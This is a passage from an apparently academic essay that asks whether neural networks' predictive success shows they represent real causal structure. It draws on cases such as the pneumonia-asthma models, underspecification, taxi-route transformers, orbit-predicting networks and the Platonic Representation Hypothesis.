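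Functional evidence supports the first claim most directly. A probe and a swap can show that a state carries information about a property and that the network uses that information, although the distality problem remains. Functional evidence gives much less support to the second claim, because a state that tracks a by-product of data collection will also lower the loss and pass the same tests if the by-product appears in the test data.

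For the third claim, an experimenter can show that the network depends on the arrangement of its states by disturbing that arrangement, as in the rewiring of the rat's place cells. To show that the arrangement matches the target, she also needs a description of the target, such as the city coordinates Gurnee and Tegmark used.

The fourth claim is the easiest to get wrong, because interventions on a network are causal experiments. They reveal causes inside the program. If a researcher changes the activation for a property and the prediction changes, then the prediction depends on the activation. It doesn't follow that the outcome in the world depends on the property. A network that minimizes squared error learns to approximate

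E(Y | X = x)

which is the average outcome among recorded cases where X happened to be x. A causal claim concerns

E(Y | do(X = x))

which is the average outcome if somebody made X equal to x. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two averages can be far apart, and no amount of work inside the network will tell them apart if the training data contain only the first kind.

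### Pneumonia and asthma

In a well-known medical case, the first three claims hold but the fourth fails. In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

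Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was in the records, but doctors found the rule absurd. According to them, hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers decided against using the neural networks, which might have learned the same pattern, or something worse, without anyone noticing.

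Suppose, using invented figures, that 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, compared with 10% of other patients, and that intensive care lowers the 15% to 6%. The hospital's records then show a death rate of 6% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. A model that reproduces these rates is accurate about outcomes under the hospital's existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would send away the patients who most needed treatment.

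In this case the asthma input denotes asthma, a real condition, and the model's relation between asthma and survival matches the one in the records. Only the causal claim, that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, is false.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with records of 14,199 patients. They used a model of the form

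log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

which gives each patient characteristic its own curve and adds terms for a limited number of pairs. Its AUC was also about 0.86, and a doctor could look at every curve. The asthma term again lowered the risk. This time doctors could see the problem and edit the term.

Caruana's model is the sort of fine-grained representation that Duede doubts networks contain, since each of its terms refers to something about patients. Interpreting the asthma term causally would still be wrong. So even if interpretability researchers divided a network into meaningful parts, they would not have shown that those parts describe causes.

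The asthma case is still a standard argument for using models that people can read. The explanation came from doctors' knowledge of hospital practice, which weakens the case as evidence, and doctors could not ethically test it by withholding intensive care from patients with asthma.

### A wrong variable that predicts better

The pneumonia models were right about their data and would mislead anyone who acted on a causal reading. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) explains how a model can predict better than a true one because it leaves something out. She divides the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

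expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation no model could predict. Bias is the error a model would make on average because it has the wrong form. Estimation variance is the error that comes from fitting the weights to a finite sample, which makes them slightly wrong. A scientist who wants to explain something tries to remove the bias, while someone who only wants to predict will accept bias if it reduces the variance by more than the bias adds to the error.

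Suppose that the truth is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance σ². The two predictors have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. A full model estimates both weights by least squares from n cases, and a small model uses only x₁. We then measure the error on fresh outcomes at the same values of x₁ and x₂.

The full model has no bias. Each weight that it estimates adds σ²/n to the average error, so its error above the noise is 2σ²/n. The small model estimates only one weight, which costs σ²/n, but it loses the part of x₂ that x₁ can't stand in for. That part is x₂ − ρx₁, and its variance is 1 − ρ², so the squared bias is β₂²(1 − ρ²). The small model therefore wins when

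β₂²(1 − ρ²) + σ²/n < 2σ²/n

which simplifies to

β₂²(1 − ρ²) < σ²/n

Leaving a true cause out of a model can improve its predictions if the cause has a weak effect, if another variable in the model correlates closely with it, or if the data are noisy and scarce.

The smaller model can predict better even when x₁ has no effect. Let β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.3, ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1. The left side is then 0.09 × 0.19 = 0.0171. With 50 cases, the right side is 0.02, so the model that uses only x₁ predicts better than the model that also includes x₂, the variable that does have an effect. With 100 cases, the right side is 0.01, and the model with both variables predicts better. The table gives each model's expected error above the noise.

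| Model | 50 cases | 100 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only (inert) | 0.0371 | 0.0271 | 0.0171 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| x₂ only (the cause) | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0 |

A model with only x₂ predicts better than both of the others at every finite sample size, so choosing the best predictor doesn't always mean choosing the wrong variable. A modeller who compared all three would often choose the right one, though no test could reveal x₂ if nobody had recorded it. The differences are also small next to the noise, which adds 1 to every entry. Even with unlimited training data, the two one-variable models differ by only 0.0171. If the data are normally distributed, the test set would need over 900 cases for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

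In the small model, the weight on x₁ averages ρβ₂ = 0.27. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero. Someone who read the weight as an effect would expect y to rise by 0.27 for each unit added to x₁, but y would not change. Shmueli cites Michael Hagerty and V. Srinivasan, who warned in 1991 against concluding that a model is truer because it predicts better.

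The algebra still holds, but its relevance to networks is open to question. Engineers usually give a network all the inputs they have and far more than 50 examples. Since 2019, research on "double descent" has also shown that test error can fall again as a model grows beyond the size at which it fits its training data perfectly. The simple bias-variance trade-off doesn't predict this. Shmueli's case is best taken as a counterexample to an inference, not as a description of how large networks go wrong.

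Common training methods do raise a similar problem at any sample size. Many of them penalize large weights, as the training of the Llama-2 probes did. If we fit both variables with unlimited data and add a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.0675 for x₁ and 0.2175 for x₂. Splitting the weight between correlated variables reduces the penalty, so the inert variable, x₁, gets almost a quarter of the total weight.

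### Equally accurate models that disagree

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the problem for whole training procedures. They call a procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, may determine which model it produces.

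Their simplest illustration comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, S people are still susceptible and I are infectious in a population of N. Infectious people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for an average of D days, so

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infections grows roughly as

I(t) ≈ I₀ exp[(β − 1/D)t]

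Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. One model might have β = 0.2 and D = 10, and another β = 0.6 and D = 2. They fit the first weeks about equally well, but the first predicts that about 80% of people will catch the disease if the epidemic runs its course, and the second predicts about 31%. Each parameter denotes something real, and the equation may be right, but the early data can't show how long people stay infectious, however well the model predicts next week's cases.

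D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs. On pixelated photographs, the spread in accuracy between copies was more than ten times as large. The researchers found similar differences in medical systems. For example, models that were equally good at detecting diabetic eye disease in images from familiar cameras differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

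John Miller and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They compared many models on several kinds of shifted data and often found a strong correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data. So doing well on one dataset is often good evidence that a model will do well on a similar one. But there were exceptions, and a correlation across many different models doesn't remove the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between near-copies.

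Underspecification supports only a limited conclusion about whether a model's parts correspond to parts of the world. If two models score equally well but disagree about a new case, at least one of them is wrong about that case, and the score doesn't show which. A scientist who trained only one would not learn of the disagreement. But the evidence from D'Amour and colleagues is about outputs, and it does not show that the models' hidden parts had different meanings.

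### Predictive features that people can't see

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that the changes alter patterns that do help to predict the right label, although many had thought of these images as bugs.

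They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using such features, because the loss does not account for adversarial changes to the input.

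Ilyas and colleagues showed that images contain patterns that predict their class but that people don't notice. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked another class at random, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the image to that class, and gave the image that class as its new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so most of the new training set would seem mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for random guessing.

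In a second, harder version, each image got the label of the class after its own in a fixed order, so its visible features were consistently paired with the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Researchers dispute parts of this interpretation. In a 2019 discussion, Gabriel Goh showed that some visible features had leaked into the randomly labelled set, which would explain part of the 63.3%. He did not find this leakage in the second version, so that version is better evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues tested non-robust features on networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. The features lost much of their usefulness, and more of it than robust features did. They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for the original classification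 task.

This disagreement is about the second of the four claims, that the property is real. Everyone accepts that the patterns predict labels in CIFAR-10. The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are reliable targets for science or artefacts of how deep networks process data. The fact that people can't see them doesn't make them artefacts, since people can't see X-rays either. But we know from many instruments and experiments that X-rays are real. Comparable evidence for a pattern in CIFAR-10 would have to come from other data and other ways of learning, and the results of Li and colleagues are a reason to doubt that the patterns have such support.

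### The same picture from two networks

The outputs of D'Amour's models diverged once the images changed, but the networks compared in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) have essentially matching outputs for every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel draws one picture.

Some of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the program randomly changed the networks that generated them. A series of visitors bred a picture of a skull, which nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a second network with the same layer structure to draw the same picture.

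Kumar and colleagues could also display each hidden neuron as a picture by plotting its activation at each pixel. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures showed the skull being built up in an orderly way that preserved its left–right symmetry. Changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, the hidden pictures looked like a jumble, and changing single weights distorted the skull in ways that didn't match its parts. They call this a fractured entangled representation, which splits what should be one piece of information into unconnected pieces and mixes together things that should be separate.

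This is stronger evidence than underspecification against inferring a network's structure from its success. Testing more pixels could not distinguish the two networks, because their outputs match on every pixel. Intervening on their internals can distinguish them, which is a reason to value functional evidence above a prediction score. But an intervention shows only how each network draws the skull. Kumar and colleagues relied on what people know about faces to say that one network divides the skull correctly, such as that the two sides match and that a jaw moves as a unit.

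The networks were tiny, each drew a single picture, and the orderly ones came from a long process of human selection. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to large models. The philosopher David Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis takes a similar position on deep learning in general. He accepts that networks often track real regularities in their targets, but thinks their understanding is "symbolically misaligned with the target system" and only weakly unifying.

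The second rectangle network is a simple case of such misalignment. It gets every perimeter right, and anyone who already knows that length and width matter can recover them from its hidden numbers a and b, as (a + b)/4 and (a − 3b)/4. But the network's success gives no reason to choose these two combinations over the others one could compute.

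## Can predictive success still be evidence that a network has captured real structure?

Predictive success could be evidence that a network as a whole has captured some of the structure behind its data. It doesn't show which of the network's hidden numbers to read as properties of the world, which would be a stronger claim. ElemNet made fairly good predictions for compounds of titanium and oxygen, although its training data in that test contained no compound with both elements. It is hard to see how the network could do this if nothing in it corresponded to the way elements combine.

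### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference, from the success of a theory to its truth. Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1970s that scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true, is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply his argument to neural networks. In outline, their version is:

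1. Well-trained networks make extremely accurate predictions about new data.
2. This would be a miracle unless their representations and computations corresponded, at least roughly, to entities and laws in the training data, and so in the natural world.
3. We should prefer an explanation of their success that doesn't require a miracle.
4. So the representations correspond to real entities, and the network contains an approximate theory of its subject.

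They argue that a network can take the place of a theory here because both condense data and then predict new cases. They also apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked quite differently. This second use is safer than the first because the researcher can inspect and change every activation. The main danger is that a very flexible recoding has produced the match.

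The weak point of the first use is the phrase "and so in the natural world". ElemNet learned from the results of calculations, so structure in those calculations is enough to explain its success without a miracle. The argument supports a conclusion about matter itself only if the calculations describe matter accurately.

Probability theory helps to show what else the argument needs. Let T be the claim that a network has captured the relevant structure, and S its success. Then

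odds of T after S = odds of T before S × P(S | T) / P(S | not T)

Suppose a network predicts successfully with probability 0.95 if it has captured the structure and 0.05 if it has not. Success then multiplies the odds that it has captured the structure by 19. If only one candidate network in a hundred captures the structure, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, and the probability that a successful network has captured it is still only 16%. Colin Howson accused the no-miracles argument of ignoring the starting odds, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2016 that we can learn about those odds from how often theories in a field succeed. With the figures above, if half of all candidates succeeded, half must have captured the structure, and the probability that a successful one had done so would be 95%.

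This reply works only if candidates that have missed the structure rarely succeed. Nearly every network that engineers publish predicts well, so the reply depends heavily on whether 0.05 is a reasonable figure for networks.

### Selection and false theories

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the success of science is no miracle, because scientists discard theories that fail. This explanation applies almost literally to networks, since training changes the weights until predictions improve, and engineers discard networks that still predict badly. A network is therefore likely to succeed on the data used to select it, whether or not it has captured real structure.

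A realist can answer that selection explains why a network fits old cases, but not why it predicts new ones. This answer is good when the new cases differ from the old ones in some important way, but weaker for the usual test, in which engineers set aside part of one dataset. In the pneumonia project, test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that was wrong about the effect of asthma would still pass.

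The history of science provides a different objection. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful in their day but whose central entities don't exist, such as the fluid that was supposed to carry heat. Some even made surprising predictions. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with a theory of light as a wave, which he believed travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which he considered absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, even though the ether doesn't exist.

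John Worrall suggested in 1989 that successful theories that were later abandoned had been right about structure. Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in later physics, although physicists gave up the ether, the medium he thought they described. If Worrall is right, predictive success is better evidence that relations in a network match relations in the world than that any particular state stands for a real thing. A network that made successful predictions using Fresnel's theory would contain useful equations, and perhaps also a variable for the ether.

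### Why learning needs suitable assumptions

Another argument for real structure starts from the number of possible inputs. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) uses the example of a photograph of his cat. The image has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. Two pixels already have 65,536 combinations, and the number of possible images of this size is far greater than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Because of this "curse of dimensionality", a system that learned by trying out an answer for each image and memorizing the result would never see more than a tiny fraction of them.

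A learner can make predictions about an unseen image only by assuming that the image resembles some seen images in the ways that matter. Such a preference for some generalizations over others is called an inductive bias. Poldrack argues that a learner generalizes well only to the degree that its bias matches the structure of the world, and that intelligent behaviour therefore requires internal states that reflect this structure.

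The networks he discusses are convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. This builds in two assumptions, that nearby pixels matter most to one another and that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. He cites work by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, who traced the success of such networks to physics, where interactions are mostly local and many laws are the same everywhere. He also notes that layers of these networks predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system, with earlier layers matching earlier brain regions, even though the networks were not trained on brain data.

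This is a convincing argument that something about a learner has to fit the world for it to learn successfully, but it supports less than Poldrack concludes. The engineers built the assumption that cats can move into the arrangement of the weights, so no activation has to represent it. The assumptions that make learning possible are also very general. Locality, for example, fits nearly everything a camera can photograph, so a network that benefits from it could still classify cats by features that merely accompany them in its training data.

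### What success after a change requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that agents learn a causal model of their environment if they keep making good decisions when it changes. This is stronger support than arguing that their success would otherwise be a miracle. An agent here is anything that makes choices to score well, including an image classifier. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

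They assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, as with a classifier, and that some change in the environment would alter the best decision. They also assume that the agent has low regret after every "local intervention" on any of the environment's variables, and after random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent may know which change has happened but can't retrain.

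For almost all tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the score. If the agent isn't optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small.

A small case shows how decisions can reveal a cause. Let X be whether a pump is on and Y whether a tank overflows, and let θ be the probability of an overflow if someone switches on the pump, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Suppose θ is 0.8. The agent has to predict whether the tank will overflow, and scores one point if it is right. Researchers tell it that with probability q someone will switch on the pump, and that otherwise someone will prevent an overflow. The probability of an overflow is then qθ, so the best prediction changes from "no" to "yes" at

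qθ = 1/2

If the researchers raised q slowly, they would find that an optimal agent switches at q = 0.625, and could calculate that θ = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. They could repeat the test with the pump off, and a different value of θ would show that the pump affects the tank.

A wrong prediction lowers the expected score by |2qθ − 1|. An agent with a regret of up to δ may therefore switch at any value of q between (1 − δ)/(2θ) and (1 + δ)/(2θ). With δ = 0.05, the researchers' estimate of θ would be between 0.76 and 0.84.

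Success on a single dataset is much weaker evidence for the same reason. The data may show only how often the pump is on when the tank overflows, and that pattern could arise whether the pump causes overflows or a safety system starts the pump in response to them. An agent that predicts correctly after someone switches the pump on by hand must have information that distinguishes these two cases.

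The theorem requires the agent to do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Nobody has tested a large network so thoroughly. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to contain part of the causal model. They also point out that rewarding an agent for coping with change doesn't guarantee that it will learn to, since no agent can learn causal structure that its training data don't determine.

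### What success at many goals requires

Agents usually alter their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and act to reach it, perhaps through a sequence of sub-goals. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

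Here a world model means a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can compute such estimates from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table shows this limit for three cases.

| Depth n | P = 0.5, best possible agent | P = 0.5, half as successful | P = 0.01, best possible agent |
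|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

An agent that does half as well as possible on very long tasks must contain an accurate model, even if it often fails. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the limit on the model's error at depth 101 is larger than the probability, so an agent can do well without knowing much about rare events.

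The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever releases a ball 30% of the time. A robot's first action commits it to getting either at most two balls or more than two from ten pulls. The chance of at most two is 38%, so a good robot chooses more than two. If the choice is instead between at most three and more than three, it chooses at most three, which has a 65% chance. Someone who sees only these two choices can infer that the lever releases a ball between about 26% and 36% of the time. With a hundred pulls, the range would be roughly a tenth as wide.

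Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with one-step goals don't need such a model. A robot that always picks the better of two levers may have learned only which one is better. It would make the same choices whether the levers worked 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%, so we can't use its choices to put a useful limit on either probability.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. The average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest for an agent that met the assumption.

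Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly using the probability of each combination, without knowing which variable affects the other. It needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them.

Both theorems are about an agent's decisions rather than its activations. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The result is therefore compatible with Duede's view that networks represent their targets globally, without stable local parts. The result makes it more plausible that a very capable agent contains real structure, but it doesn't help determine what a particular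 direction in activation space means.

### Good directions from a bad map

City streets are a convenient test of whether a network must capture real structure to predict well, because everyone can agree on the correct map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started with the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They turned the rides into lists of directions, such as "east, north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One training set contained shortest routes, another routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third random walks.

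The networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and a probe could read the taxi's current location from their activations.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the map if, after every possible route, it allows every legal turn and no illegal one. But a network that is nearly perfect on this test can still be very far from the map. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are seldom full.

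They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different intersections, it should find the continuations that are legal from one and illegal from the other. The random Connect Four program fails the second test completely because it treats all positions alike.

On these tests, the taxi networks were far from the true map. The street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from each network's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours on them, which a mostly correct map should have prevented. This is evidence against the objection that the tests exaggerate rare mistakes by counting a turn as allowed whenever its probability is above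 some small threshold.

The result fits the theorems well. The networks didn't need an accurate map to succeed on ordinary trips, but without one they couldn't handle a change. The result also shows the limits of probing, because a probe can read the current location from a network that has no coherent record of how locations connect.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted where planets would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity, which also applies to many things besides orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would learn anything like Newton's law.

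They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws, with randomly chosen masses and starting positions, and trained a transformer to predict the next position in each sequence. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on the planet. If the network already had something like Newtonian mechanics inside it, it should have needed few examples to learn

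F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Its predicted forces were poor. A search for the formula that best described them, across many solar systems, produced laws with no resemblance to Newton's, and a different law for each sample of data.

Their general method is to study how a network extrapolates from very little data. In a game, for example, they give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few sequences of moves with these labels. They repeat this many times with new labels and compute two numbers:

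R-IB = P(same prediction | same position)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

A network that has learned to base its predictions on board positions should score well on both R-IB and D-IB. A network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the whole board. This is compatible with the experiments in which researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, because a network can use such a representation to choose moves and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task. But the finding does weaken the inference that a network containing a structure will use it for any new task.

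A network with only Kepler's ellipses would still have captured real structure, and a scientist who found the ellipses in it would have learned something true about planets. But the network would not have captured what causes the ellipses. The transformer's shifting force laws suggest that it, too, lacked the cause.

In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the network's inductive biases. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens. One bias that matters is spatial smoothness, the assumption that nearby positions are similar. Another is the length of the history available to the network. Networks learned Keplerian solutions when given a long history and Newtonian ones when given a short history.

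Some algebra suggests why history matters. Measured from the sun, at distance r and angle φ, every elliptical orbit satisfies

1/r = A + B cos φ + C sin φ

Three past positions are enough to work out A, B and C, so a network with a long history can fit the ellipse and follow it round. A network that sees only the last two positions has too little to fit an ellipse this way. The natural rule for it is

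next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² GM × current / r³

where M is the sun's mass, Δt is the time between observations, and positions are vectors from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is Newton's gravity. To predict well, the network has to compute something close to it.

So two networks can predict the same orbits, one by fitting curves and the other by computing a force, depending on a design choice. This makes it harder to infer from a network's accuracy that it has captured the real structure. The result also supports Poldrack, because the successful design builds in the true assumption that a planet's next move depends on its present state and not on its distant past. The researchers knew Newton's laws when they judged which network had found the right solution. Someone who didn't know them could still learn something by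 changing the task. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, its older positions would belong to the wrong ellipse, and the network that fitted curves to them should do worse than the one that computed a force.

### Agreement between networks

If many different networks arrived at the same internal structure, that might suggest they had all found something real. This is the idea behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that larger and more capable networks organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when one network learned from images and another from text. They argue that this happens because all the networks are approaching a model of the one reality behind the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain this convergence.

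The measurements compare similarities. For a network f and inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, a function called a kernel gives the similarity of the two activation patterns, for instance

K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Two networks are aligned if they represent the same inputs as similar, even if their activations have nothing else in common. For example, a vision network and a language model are more aligned if the first places photographs of a beagle and a poodle close together and the second does the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that alignment between vision and language models was still limited. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this was strong or weak.

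Large networks can also look aligned by accident. Take 100 inputs and let two networks assign each one a random direction in a space of d dimensions. The networks have nothing in common. If we score them by the cosine of the angle between their two tables of similarities, the expected result is about

1 / (1 + 99/d)

This value is 0.09 with 10 dimensions and 0.99 with 10,000. With many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so in both tables each input is similar only to itself.

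In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for this problem by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling one network's inputs, so that the beagle's photograph was paired with some other caption. Much of the reported convergence then disappeared, but the networks still matched on close neighbours, meaning the few inputs most similar to a given one. The researchers called this more modest view "Aristotelian".

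Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not show what the networks represent. The disjunction problem would remain, because two perfectly aligned networks could both respond to horses and to cows at night. Alignment is also compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think a better case for the hypothesis would have to examine what the shared structures do in particular tasks.

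That is right about content, but agreement between networks can still be good evidence that something real lies behind the data. In the early 20th century, Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by showing that very different experiments, from the motion of grains in water to radioactivity, gave roughly the same number of molecules in a fixed amount of substance. The experiments had little in common that could have produced the same wrong answer. Networks trained on the internet share much more, because people choose what to photograph and also write the captions. A vision network and a language model could therefore agree because both reflect human interests. Agreement between networks trained on data from different kinds of instrument would be more like Perrin's case.

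### How much a success proves

In all these cases, how strongly a success supports the presence of structure depends on how likely the success would have been without it. Suppose we think a taxi network is equally likely to have learned a map or a collection of shortcuts. To use invented figures, if 99% of networks with a map and 90% of those with shortcuts would pass a test on ordinary trips, passing raises the probability of a map only from 50% to 52%. If 90% of networks with a map but only 5% of those with shortcuts would pass a test with closed streets, passing that test raises the probability from 50% to 95%. A longer test on ordinary trips would help little, since the shortcuts work there too.

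The strength of predictive success as evidence depends on which shortcuts the test rules out. This favours success after interventions, at long and varied goals, and at predicting quantities that had no part in the training. ElemNet's test on compounds of titanium and oxygen required it to combine what it had learned about each element separately, which is more demanding than a test on compounds from the same mixture as the training data. But the random forest also did moderately well, so a quite different kind of model could achieve much of the same success. The right answers were also calculated, so separating the structure of matter from the structure of the calculations would take a comparison with measured energies where the calculations are known to be wrong.

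None of these successes identifies a part of the network that holds the structure, and the theorems of Richens and his co-authors don't depend on finding one. Their methods extract the world model by giving the agent choices to make. If a network had passed the harder tests, a scientist could similarly learn about the network's subject matter by testing it on well-chosen cases and comparing its answers, without assigning a meaning to any of its activations.

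## What further premises does an inference from a network to the world need?

Suppose a chemist runs ElemNet on a compound nobody has made, without looking at the network's activations. It outputs a strongly negative formation energy, and she concludes that the real compound would be stable. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, in which a model yields a statement P and we conclude that a claim C holds for the target. This inference needs a further premise, as do any conclusions she draws from the clusters in layer 1. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several such premises.

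### A checkerboard and a key

Sullivan thinks that networks in science work like toy models, and one of her examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two groups of people on a checkerboard with some empty squares. Each person wants a certain share of their neighbours, say at least three out of eight, to belong to their own group, and moves if they have fewer. A woman with exactly three stays, but if one of them leaves, she moves too, which may leave one of her old neighbours with too few. The board tends to end up in large blocks of a single group, even though nobody required a majority.

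Sullivan argues that Schelling's model can represent cities even though no city is much like its board, where moving costs nothing, institutional racism doesn't exist and people care about only one thing. She relies on James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target when an interpretive function, or key, turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. Segregation is inevitable on the board, but the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have a mild preference of this kind is susceptible to segregation. A key can also undo a distortion. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

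An inference from a network to the world needs two translations. Sullivan discusses a network that Andre Esteva and colleagues trained in 2017 to recognize melanoma in photographs of skin. First, an interpretability method converts the network's weights into a description people can understand, such as which differences in pigmentation contributed most to a result. Then a key turns that description into a claim about skin, for example that these differences may be signs of melanoma. The first translation can go wrong too, because an interpretability method is itself an idealized model of the network.

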